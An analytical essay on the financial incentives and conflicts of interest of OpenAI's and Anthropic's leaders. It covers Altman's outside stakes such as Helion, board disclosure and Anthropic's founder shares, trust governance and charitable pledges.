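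Altman's answer to Kennedy was accurate if "equity" meant shares in his own name. But Kennedy was asking about money, and a listener would have concluded that Altman could gain nothing from OpenAI's success. He doesn't seem to have hidden the interest for long, since Robison mentioned it five weeks after the hearing and reported that Altman considered it "immaterial". It looks more like a careless answer than a plan to deceive, though Senate testimony calls for more care.

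### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Altman was also the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund that invests in young AI companies. In February 2024 OpenAI said it had put the fund "in Sam's name" because it wanted to start quickly and, given its structure, this was the easiest way. It said the arrangement had always been temporary and that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April 2024 he no longer owned it.

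A manager can control a venture fund without receiving income from it. In a typical fund, outside investors supply nearly all the money, and the manager owns a separate entity that controls the fund, charges a yearly fee and keeps perhaps 20% of the profits. The manager can keep control while signing a contract that passes the fee and that share of the profits to someone else. Only the fund's contracts could confirm that Altman had done so.

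However, control of such a fund is valuable in itself, because whoever runs it can choose which startups receive money and OpenAI's endorsement. Altman also had his own startup investments to consider. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had not told the board he owned the fund. Directors who were relying on his independence needed to know that, even if he could never profit from it.

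### The 2024 equity talks and Altman's regret

In September 2024, as OpenAI planned its restructuring, the press reported that Altman might receive a 7% stake, which Fortune (2024) valued at more than $10 billion. Altman and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a meeting that investors were concerned that Altman had no stake. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, said the board had discussed whether giving Altman equity would help the company and its mission, but had not discussed figures or made a decision, according to Fortune (2024).

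Altman never received the grant. It would have been much harder to justify in 2024 than in 2019, when OpenAI's units might easily have ended up worthless. A 7% stake in 2024 would have been a $10 billion payment, largely for work he had already done without it. It would also have diluted the other owners. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, issuing Altman 7% of the company in new shares would have cut the nonprofit's stake from 26% to about 24%, a loss of roughly $9 billion.

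Altman now wishes he had accepted a stake at the start. In an interview that *Vanity Fair* published in October 2026, he called having no equity a "big trust-destroying thing" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He said most people do not think about the world in the way that had led him to refuse. At a *New York Times* conference in November, Brockman recalled urging him to take equity when they were setting up the company. "I should have listened to Greg," Altman said, according to NDTV Profit.

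Altman's explanation has some merit. People understand why a founder with 5% of a company works hard at it, and can allow for that motive when they listen to him. If they cannot see a motive, they may suspect a worse one. But the explanation also treats the problem as one of public perception. People may have lost trust because "no equity" turned out to omit the Y Combinator interest, and because Altman could profit from OpenAI's contracts with other companies. Taking a stake in 2019 would not have removed either reason for suspicion.

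### Does having no stake remove financial bias?

The case for a leader without a stake is roughly that they gain nothing when the company earns more, and so have no financial reason to put profit ahead of the mission. On this view, directors and the public can trust the leader's judgement when the two conflict.

The argument works reasonably well for decisions that affect the value of OpenAI as a whole. Suppose delaying a product for safety reasons would reduce the company's value by 5%. Brockman would lose about $1.5 billion on paper, while Altman would lose only a little through Y Combinator. Altman has said that after a stock market listing OpenAI will put its mission first even if the share price "falls a lot", and keeping that promise would cost him far less than it would cost Brockman.

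The decision to postpone that listing is weaker evidence. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports Altman's view that concerns about AI safety made 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to list. A chief executive with billions in unsold shares would have had a personal reason to list sooner. But the *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay after shares in Musk's SpaceX jumped and then fell following its listing, so there were good commercial reasons to wait as well.

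The argument fails for OpenAI's contracts with companies that Altman partly owns. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes a document shown at the trial listing his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. At the end of 2025 they included about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. The size of a contract is a poor guide to the size of the conflict, since his stake in Cerebras was only $3.2 million despite its $10 billion contract with OpenAI.

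Having no stake in OpenAI makes this kind of conflict worse. Suppose OpenAI overpays a supplier by $300 million, Altman owns a third of the supplier, and the supplier's value rises by the same amount. Altman gains $100 million and loses almost nothing as an owner of OpenAI. If he held 7% of OpenAI, he would lose $21 million, so the temptation would be weaker, but he would still come out $79 million ahead. Boards of listed companies typically pay top executives in shares and bar them from taking significant stakes in outside ventures, according to Mint, but OpenAI did neither with Altman.

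Motives other than money can also bias a leader. In 2023 Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator and Altman's mentor, gave the *New York Times* two possible reasons why Altman would work on something that would not make him richer: he had enough money, and "he likes power". (Gruber points out that Graham must have a large indirect interest in OpenAI himself.) When *Vanity Fair* asked Altman in 2026 whether he did the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true", but then described wanting the most interesting and impactful job in the world.

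Altman's co-founders had raised the same doubt earlier. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that during the 2017 talks Brockman and Sutskever asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it affect your political goals?" Altman told the jury that he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

A leader who wants influence has many of the same reasons as a shareholder to grow quickly and stay ahead of rivals, since a bigger OpenAI gives its chief executive more influence. This motive is harder to manage in one way, because Altman would lose most of what OpenAI gives him if the board dismissed him, while Brockman could keep his shares. Altman may therefore have a stronger reason to resist the directors who could remove him. At the trial, Molo noted that Altman was chief executive of both the nonprofit and the company it oversees, and asked whether he would fire himself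 if he stepped out of line. "I have no present intent of doing so," Altman said. The decision would not be his alone, because the nonprofit's other seven directors are all independent by OpenAI's definition.

Investors object to the arrangement for a different reason. "Typically, you'd be concerned if the CEO didn't have aligned interest," the venture capitalist Andy Harrison told Fortune in 2024. This is Jensen and Meckling's argument, and it is a good one for an ordinary company. But at OpenAI, a weaker tie to shareholders was supposed to protect the mission. Altman's small salary doesn't appear to depend on how well OpenAI serves that mission, so no financial incentive replaces that tie, and the arrangement relies on his own motives and on the board.

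### Helion and the $500 million proposal

Helion is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. No company has shown that this can work commercially, and Helion has no revenue. Altman recruited it to Y Combinator, became its chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021. In court he confirmed that he owned roughly a third of the company, a stake worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to GeekWire.

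Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 the two companies signed an agreement about future energy supplies. Altman said he had recused himself "on both sides" and had not signed the agreement.

In January 2025 Helion raised money at a valuation of $5.4 billion. Mint reports that Altman asked SoftBank to take part while SoftBank was negotiating its $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank agreed, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. OpenAI spent nothing on the Helion deal, and there is no evidence that it gave SoftBank better terms in return. But SoftBank had an obvious reason to please Altman while it was negotiating with OpenAI.

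Helion had said that its seventh machine, Polaris, was on track to produce more electricity in 2024 than it consumed, but the company missed that date and began to run short of cash. It planned to raise about $1 billion, and Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million of it at a valuation of about $35 billion.

The price of new shares in a funding round also sets the paper value of existing shares. The table shows the effect on a 1% holding and on Altman's stake before dilution, which would have reduced each existing holding by about 3%.

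| Helion's valuation | A 1% holding | Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion, January 2025 | $54 million | $1.65 billion |
| $15.5 billion, June 2026 | $155 million | $4.7 billion |
| $35 billion, Altman's proposal | $350 million | $10.7 billion |

A $500 million investment would have bought OpenAI about 1.4% of Helion and helped raise the value of Altman's stake by about $9 billion. That gain would have been useful to him even if he never sold a share. According to Mint, he has pledged startup shares as collateral for a line of credit from JPMorgan, which he uses to make other investments. More valuable collateral can support more borrowing.

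Helion's next funding round suggests that the company was not worth the $35 billion at which OpenAI was to buy shares. Helion (2026) announced in June that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, including the new money. At that valuation, the shares OpenAI was to buy for $500 million would have been worth about $220 million. Even the lower price did not come from a neutral buyer, because Thrive Capital, which led the round, is a large investor in OpenAI and, Mint reports, a loyal backer of Altman.

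OpenAI refused to invest. Staff who considered the proposal doubted Helion's technology and saw no immediate benefit to OpenAI. Some avoided the Slack channel set up to discuss it because they worried that their messages might end up in court. The refusal is evidence that OpenAI can turn Altman down, but it is a bad sign that some employees assessing their chief executive's investment were afraid to write down what they thought.

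### The electricity deal

OpenAI did agree to a different deal in March 2026, which gave it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of electricity from Helion by 2035, about as much power as 25 Hoover Dams generate. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* gave an earlier target of 5 gigawatts by 2030. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* reported that the deal would guarantee OpenAI 12.5% of Helion's production. For 50 gigawatts to be 12.5% of the total, Helion would have to produce 400 gigawatts by 2035. Altman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI had never received any power from Helion.

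The Helion deal may well be sensible for OpenAI, which needs enormous amounts of electricity. A right to buy power that may never exist probably costs OpenAI little and could be very valuable if fusion works. Microsoft had already agreed to buy electricity from Helion.

The contract also benefited Altman, whether or not OpenAI ever buys electricity. Mint reports that Helion cited it when asking investors for money. *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile article by the Chinese technology publication 新智元 that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, put his stake in Helion at $4.1 billion or more after the June round. That is lower than the table's figure but more than double the stake's value at the end of 2025. It is not known how much of the rise came from the contract.

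### What Altman meant by recusal

Altman said in court that his recusal from the Helion deals covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". It did not cover his earlier role in promoting the company. In 2022 he suggested Helion to OpenAI and persuaded it that the technology was promising. He also proposed the $500 million investment. The people making the decision therefore already knew what their chief executive wanted when he stepped aside.

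A wider recusal would have been hard to arrange. Altman said he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, so staying out of every discussion that could affect Helion, including talks with its competitors, would have kept him from doing much of his job. Selling the Helion stake or putting someone else in charge of buying energy would have been a more complete remedy.

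In March 2026 Altman left Helion's board. Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026) reports that he felt he could not remain on both boards as OpenAI and Helion prepared to work together. He acknowledged that he would keep his financial interest in Helion and would still have to stay out of negotiations. Leaving the board ended his legal duty to act in Helion's interests, which could have conflicted with his duty to OpenAI, but it did not change what he stood to gain.

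Altman used the word "recusal" even more loosely about Reddit. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to a deal for Reddit's data, reportedly worth $200 million. Fortune (2024) reported that Reddit's share prospectus had shown that entities connected to Altman owned 8.7% of the company. If the deal raised Reddit's value by $200 million, those entities gained about $17 million. Altman took part in the negotiations, but told the court that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve the final terms, an arrangement he called "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

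He described disclosure followed by board approval, which can be a good safeguard. He said he took part because the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and the board asked him to help because he knew the most about it. A board may reasonably decide that it needs a conflicted person's knowledge, but it should then check the price more carefully than if that person had been absent from the negotiation.

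### Stoke Space

In the summer of 2025 Altman approached Stoke Space, a rocket company, about working with OpenAI to put data centres in space. According to Mint, he proposed that OpenAI buy the company or take a controlling stake in it. Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, the venture firm that is now the couple's family office. The size of the holding is not public, so the family's potential gain is impossible to estimate.

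The purchase talks had lapsed by December, when Altman told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. In February 2026 he called data centres in space "ridiculous", although discussions about a rocket-launch agreement continued that year. He may have wanted Stoke partly to compete with Musk's SpaceX. If so, rivalry could have biased his judgement even if his family had owned no shares.

OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup that Altman helped to found. His spokesperson told the *Journal* that he sits on its board but owns no equity in it. The investment therefore could not enrich him through shares, though he could still favour the company because he helped to start it.

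### What the board knew in November 2023

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. His investments were part of the reason. Mint reports that some directors thought he had disclosed too little about his startups for them to understand how he might benefit from deals he pursued for OpenAI.

They had other reasons, which may have mattered more. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that year, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Altman denies lying and blames miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

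The directors knew about Helion. Altman had asked the board to consider working with it a year earlier, and Fortune (2023) described him as its main backer in May 2023. But they seem to have lacked a full account of what else he owned. Altman had invested in hundreds of startups, many too obscure for a director to recognise as his when their names appeared in a proposed contract.

Altman testified in 2026 that his conflicts were fully disclosed. This may not fully contradict the directors, because he could have declared his interest in each deal as it came up without giving them a list of his investments. But disclosing interests deal by deal lets the chief executive decide what counts as a conflict. The directors also bear some responsibility, since they could have demanded a complete list every year and made providing it a condition of his job.

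### The unpublished conflict policy and official inquiries

Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The new board said it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an audit committee to review the conflicts of directors and officers, including Altman. It never disclosed the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the policy covers a spouse's investments, who decides when Altman must step aside, or whether he may propose a deal in which he has an interest.

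Altman made the Stoke Space and $500 million Helion proposals after the board had adopted the new policy, so either the policy allowed them or he did not follow it. It seems more likely that the policy allowed them, because there are no reports that the board disciplined him.

On 8 May 2026, during the Musk trial, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about the Helion proposal. The committee said it was investigating whether nonprofit money invested in startups was inflating the value of companies that executives partly owned. It asked for a briefing, all documents about the audit committee, and every version of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy since 2015, with a deadline of 22 May.

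Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* quotes the letter's accusation that Altman had "a history of self-dealing". According to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026), the states worried that their pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI shares after a listing, because such funds often hold the whole market. The attorneys general asked the SEC to ensure that OpenAI's filings disclosed conflicts of interest and executives' transactions. The SEC declined to comment.

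These letters add little evidence that Altman did anything wrong. The House letter relies on press coverage, mainly the same *Wall Street Journal* investigation, and the accusation of self-dealing is not a finding by any court or regulator. The letters matter more because they demand documents that OpenAI has kept private.

### What a share prospectus would reveal

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. It confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the SEC in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Altman ruled out a 2026 listing but said on 18 November that OpenAI still planned to go public eventually, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

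Some figures from the confidential filing have leaked. 新智元 cites a report by the news site The Information that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties (people or companies with close ties to OpenAI). Much of that money went to Microsoft for computing power, so the figure provides almost no information about companies that Altman owns, though the article presents it as evidence that he was enriching himself.

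A public prospectus would be more informative. US rules require a company to describe any recent transaction worth more than $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive or a close relative has a material interest. It must usually state the amount involved and the value of that person's interest, and explain how it reviews such transactions. OpenAI would therefore have to at least outline its conflict policy. It would probably also have to describe its contracts with Helion. Because the rules cover spouses, the same would apply to any agreement with Stoke Space if the family's interest was material. The prospectus would also disclose Altman's pay and any OpenAI shares he held.

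The rules would not give the public a full list of Altman's investments, because they do not cover companies that do no business with OpenAI. They cover only completed and currently proposed transactions, so a deal that OpenAI had rejected would probably not appear. The public knows about the $500 million Helion proposal only because people familiar with it talked to the *Wall Street Journal*.

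## Anthropic's founders: uncapped shares and a pledge to give most of them away

Anthropic published a share prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of OpenAI's charter, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The founders knew OpenAI's capped partnership well but took ordinary shares with no return cap, and later promised to give 80% of them away. They also set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now elects most of Anthropic's directors and whose trustees hold no Anthropic shares.

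### Seven nearly equal stakes

The seven founders own almost identical amounts, according to holdings from the revised prospectus listed by the Indian newspaper Financial Express. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has the fewest shares, at 241.4 million, and her brother Dario has the most, at 245.3 million. Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah fall in between. Together the founders hold about 1.70 billion shares, worth $141 billion at the offer price of $83, or about $20 billion each.

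These stakes are small as percentages of the company. In *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Lichtenberg (2026) calculated that Anthropic had about 16.9 billion shares in June, counting options and convertible notes as shares. Each founder therefore owned about 1.4% before the offering, less than half of Brockman's 3.5% of OpenAI, although only OpenAI ever had a return cap. One reason is dilution, since Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

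Before the filing, the public knew little about who owned what. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) noted that Dario Amodei had said on a podcast that the founders' shares were roughly equal, and cited an unnamed person who put Amodei's stake at about 2%. The prospectus gave exact numbers three weeks before the public could buy shares.

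The table counts only options and stock units that vest within 60 days, about 2.8 million for each founder. It also leaves out Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic since the beginning and is often called a co-founder. Anthropic does not count him as one in the prospectus, so the size of his stake is unknown.

Each founder planned to sell just over 3.3 million shares in the offering, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian news report. At $83 a share, that is about $275 million before costs, and only 1.4% of each founder's holding. Anthropic's staff had been able to sell earlier, but on much tighter terms. In May 2025 the company offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone with at least two years' service, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become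 millionaires this month*.

The founders cannot sell most of their remaining shares for up to a year after the offering, so nearly all of their wealth will depend on Anthropic's share price for at least that long.

### One share with 50.1% of the votes

A founder with 1.4% of an ordinary listed company would have 1.4% of the votes. Anthropic's founders have far more, through a single special share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

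| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, with legal exceptions | Yes |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Staff other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |

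Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to cast the LLC's entire 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Four of the seven founders can therefore decide any such vote, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Amodei siblings would need two of the other five founders to vote with them to form that majority.

Issuing new shares does not reduce the founders' 50.1%, whereas Musk said new investors would have diluted the majority he wanted at OpenAI. But seven people share the founders' majority, and it does not apply to most board seats.

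Founders can fulfil their 80% giving pledge and still hold ten times as many shares as they need to remain members of Founder LLC. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a founder remains a member by keeping at least 2% of the Class A shares he or she held at the time of the offering. For someone with 243 million shares, that is about 4.9 million, worth $403 million at the offer price and less than 0.03% of the company.

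Many founders of technology companies avoid selling or donating shares because they would lose control, and Anthropic's founders do not have that excuse. But Jensen and Meckling would expect someone who owns 0.03% of a company and helps to control it to be careless with the other owners' money. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, Anthropic makes a similar point in its prospectus, warning investors that the interests of the founders and the Trust may differ from those of other shareholders.

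The same separation looks better for the mission. A founder who had given away 98% of their shares would gain much less from putting profit first, and would still have a say in resisting investors who wanted to. Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a draft of the filing quoted by The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. For now, however, the founders have both the votes and nearly all of their shares.

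### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is Anthropic's main answer to this problem. Anthropic created it in 2023 and gave it special shares, called Class T, that let it elect a growing number of directors, starting with one of five. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. By October the Trust could choose four of the seven directors.

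Anthropic designed the Trust for five people with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and meant them to have no financial interest in the company. The trustees hold no shares and receive none of the profits. Anthropic says it pays them only for their time and service. Weinberg and Pau reported that this pay amounts to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which is a good income for a part-time role but does not depend on Anthropic's share price.

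The pay might still make a trustee reluctant to upset the company. Existing trustees choose new ones after consulting Anthropic, so the company has some influence over appointments but does not control them.

The ban on trustees owning shares in Anthropic covers only what they have now, and their future careers are harder to deal with. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined the Trust, and said that trustees have no financial stake in the company. In August he left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he favoured the company while he was a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for an executive job, with the shares that usually come with it, has a financial reason to please the people who could offer it. Requiring trustees to wait a few years before working for Anthropic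 would reduce this temptation.

His departure left three trustees: Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust. Shah works in global health, one of the fields where organisations hope to receive some of the founders' money. He would not profit personally from such gifts, so this tie is much weaker than owning shares, but a higher share price could still benefit causes he cares about.

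The rule against owning shares applies to the trustees but not to the directors they elect, and Anthropic's prospectus describes only the trustees as "financially disinterested". Directors of listed companies often receive part of their pay in shares, and stock exchange rules still count them as independent. The trustees can choose directors who would put safety first, but those directors may still gain financially when the share price rises.

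The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this in 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the prospectus. The Trust would have to act through the directors it elects, who together have enough board votes to remove him. If they refused, the Trust could replace them and try again.

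After OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with the company while it was designing the Trust, thought it could. Hadfield seems right that the board has the formal power to do this. Anthropic's directors, unlike those of OpenAI's nonprofit, owe duties to shareholders, which may make them more cautious, but a majority could still lose confidence in the chief executive.

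### Who can overrule the trustees

A supermajority of shareholders can change the rules that the trustees' power depends on. Anthropic's outside lawyers described this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a safeguard against trustees who behaved badly. They wrote that the required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful.

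In 2023, the power to overrule the Trust seemed to belong to investors. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now overrule it if they act together. The employees' Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters, are presumably part of how this works.

The change protects the Trust from big outside investors such as Amazon and Google. It also means that nearly all the people who can overrule the disinterested trustees own Anthropic shares. Staff with valuable stakes helped force Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023. At Anthropic, founders and staff who objected to a decision by the Trust would have a formal way to reverse it. They might do so for good reasons, for example if three trustees with little technical knowledge made a serious mistake. But the trustees are most useful when safety would cost insiders a lot of money, which is also when insiders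 would have the strongest motive to overrule them.

Sources differ on the Trust's other powers. Weinberg and Pau described electing directors as its one major formal power, whereas Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says that it can also block important decisions. The article, published four days before Anthropic's prospectus and more than three years after the company created the Trust, criticised Anthropic for not disclosing the Trust's terms. Until the prospectus came out, outsiders had little way to check the trustees' independence.

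Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the Trust to take over once enough of them have left. He thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Once the founders' special share has ended, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to Reuters. That would slow a hostile takeover, because a buyer could replace only about a third of the board each year.

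### Family ties in the prospectus

Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director. His sister, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board that supervises him and sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to make nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board. Anthropic set up the Trust to make its board more independent, but the Trust's control also allows an executive to help choose directors. The Trust still has the final say on four of the seven seats, and only independent directors serve on the audit and pay committees.

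The shareholding table also covers spouses. Daniela Amodei's total includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic. At $83 each, they would be worth at most $22 million before the cost of exercising the options, compared with her own $20 billion. The rules for a public offering require this disclosure, whereas readers of OpenAI's announcements cannot learn what Altman's husband owns in Stoke Space.

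Dario Amodei's total includes 4.6 million shares that he has given to donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which donors can recommend grants but cannot take the money back. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei still votes the shares under proxy agreements. The gift was worth about $384 million at the offer price.

The rule on transactions of more than $120,000 also applies to Anthropic and covers jobs for close relatives of executives and directors. It does not cover the founders' private plans for their money, which involve much larger sums.

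### What the founders have pledged

Dario Amodei set out the pledge in an essay in January 2026. He argued that people who become rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects, and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Anthropic's prospectus states that each of the seven founders has pledged 80% of their personal equity in the company to philanthropic causes.

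At the offer price the arithmetic is as follows:

- All seven holdings: 1.70 billion shares × $83 = $141 billion
- The pledged 80%: $113 billion
- The remaining 20%: $28 billion, or about $4 billion for each founder

The Associated Press puts the pledge at $112 billion, which fits Lichtenberg's slightly lower share count. Sataua's estimate of nearly $80 billion predates the offering and uses the $58.90 a share that private investors had paid in the spring. For comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025.

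A founder who keeps the pledge gives away 80 cents of every dollar, whatever Anthropic is worth, whereas OpenAI's return cap limited profits only at a very high valuation.

Unlike a cap on returns, the pledge is not a contract. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not fixed the timing, the amounts or the recipients. They may give to working charities, to their own private foundations or to donor-advised funds, which have no duty to pay out a minimum each year. A founder could therefore technically fulfil the pledge long before any of the money reached a person in need.

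It is slightly unclear whether the pledge covers shares that the founders sell. In June, Fortune (2026) described the pledge as 80% of the founders' wealth, but the prospectus refers to their equity. If a founder sells shares and keeps the cash, 80% of the remaining equity is less than 80% of everything they have earned from Anthropic. The sales planned for November were too small to make much difference, but larger ones could.

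There are reasons to think the founders' pledge is sincere. According to an Associated Press report on KSL, Kaplan and Dario Amodei became friends as doctoral students while discussing which charities could do the most good, long before either had much to give. Amodei's $384 million gift is also irrevocable. It is only about 2.4% of what he has promised, but the pledge is less than a year old and the founders cannot yet freely sell or give away most of their shares.

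Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He expects donors from AI companies to give away their money faster, because many of them believe the next few years are unusually important.

### The company's fund and the staff match

News reports often add the founders' pledge to two other promises, but different people pay for them and control them.

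Anthropic itself owns the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it announced on 18 October 2026. It put 846.8 million shares into the Fund, 5% of its total shares in June, worth $70 billion at the offer price. The Fund is a limited liability company, not a charity. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* explains that Anthropic chose this structure so that it could pay groups of people directly, as well as charities. It might, for example, help workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

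Anthropic owns the Fund, so the shares set aside in it remain within the company's reach. The ban on private inurement does not apply to the Fund, and no attorney general supervises it as a charity. OpenAI's nonprofit has a larger stake and stricter legal duties. By late November Anthropic had not published the Fund's governance rules or a timetable for giving the shares away, though it promised more details within months.

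The board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline. These additions are at the board's discretion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would make the next addition possible at $124.50 a share. An extra 2% would then be worth roughly $42 billion.

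All of Anthropic's shareholders pay for the Fund, because giving its shares away dilutes everyone's stake. The founders own about a tenth of the company, so they bear about $7 billion of the cost of a $70 billion gift, whereas they would bear the whole cost of their own pledge.

Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge to charity, adding three for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff. A long-serving employee who pledges 1,000 shares at $83 each therefore directs $332,000 to charity at a personal cost of $83,000. About half of the staff take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*.

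TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion at a share price of $95, which would require about $53 billion in matching shares. Those figures imply that roughly $15 billion of the pledges qualify for the three-to-one match and $8 billion for the lower match.

| | Shares | Value at $83 | Who chooses the recipients | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1.36 billion | $113 billion | Each founder | Founders can revoke it |
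| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | Anthropic | Shares set aside, but no timetable for gifts |
| Staff pledges and match | About 800 million (estimate) | $66 billion | Employees, often through donor-advised funds | Anthropic has filed written terms for the match |

The founders' pledge is the largest of the three but has the weakest terms, while the match has the firmest. Anthropic says that a total of about 20% of its shares will serve public purposes. The table's figures add up to a little under 18% of the June share count, so either Anthropic rounded up or staff have pledged more than TechCrunch estimated. Nearly half of that total depends on the seven founders keeping the intentions they had in 2026.

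### Does the pledge remove the conflict of interest?

If delaying a new model for safety reasons reduced Anthropic's value by 5%, a founder's $20 billion stake would fall by about $1 billion. If the founder keeps the pledge, he or she would personally lose only $200 million of that, and charities would lose the other $800 million. Brockman, who has announced no comparable pledge, would bear all of a similar loss himself.

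So the pledge clearly reduces what a founder can spend on himself or herself by putting profit first. Whether it reduces the temptation depends on how much the founder cares about the giving. Let *w* be the value that a founder places on a dollar given to a favourite cause, compared with a dollar kept. For someone with *N* shares, a rise of $1 in the share price is then worth

N × (0.2 + 0.8w).

With 243 million shares, the results are:

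| Value of a dollar given away (*w*) | Value to the founder of a $1 rise in the share price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $49 million |
| 0.5 | $146 million |
| 1 | $243 million |
| 2 | $437 million |

A founder who had made no pledge and wanted to keep everything would value the rise at $243 million. The pledge therefore cuts the financial motive by 80% for a founder who doesn't value charity, and not at all for one who values a donated dollar as much as a dollar kept. But the founder who doesn't value charity is also the most likely to revoke the pledge, so the pledge is least credible from the people whose motives it would change most.

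*w* is quite plausibly above 1 for some of the founders, because each would keep about $4 billion and a fifth billion would add little to anyone's life. A donor who believes that $5,000 can save a life would see the $800 million lost in the example as 160,000 deaths. Such a donor might rush a product out with a clear conscience, while a greedier person would at least suspect their own motives.

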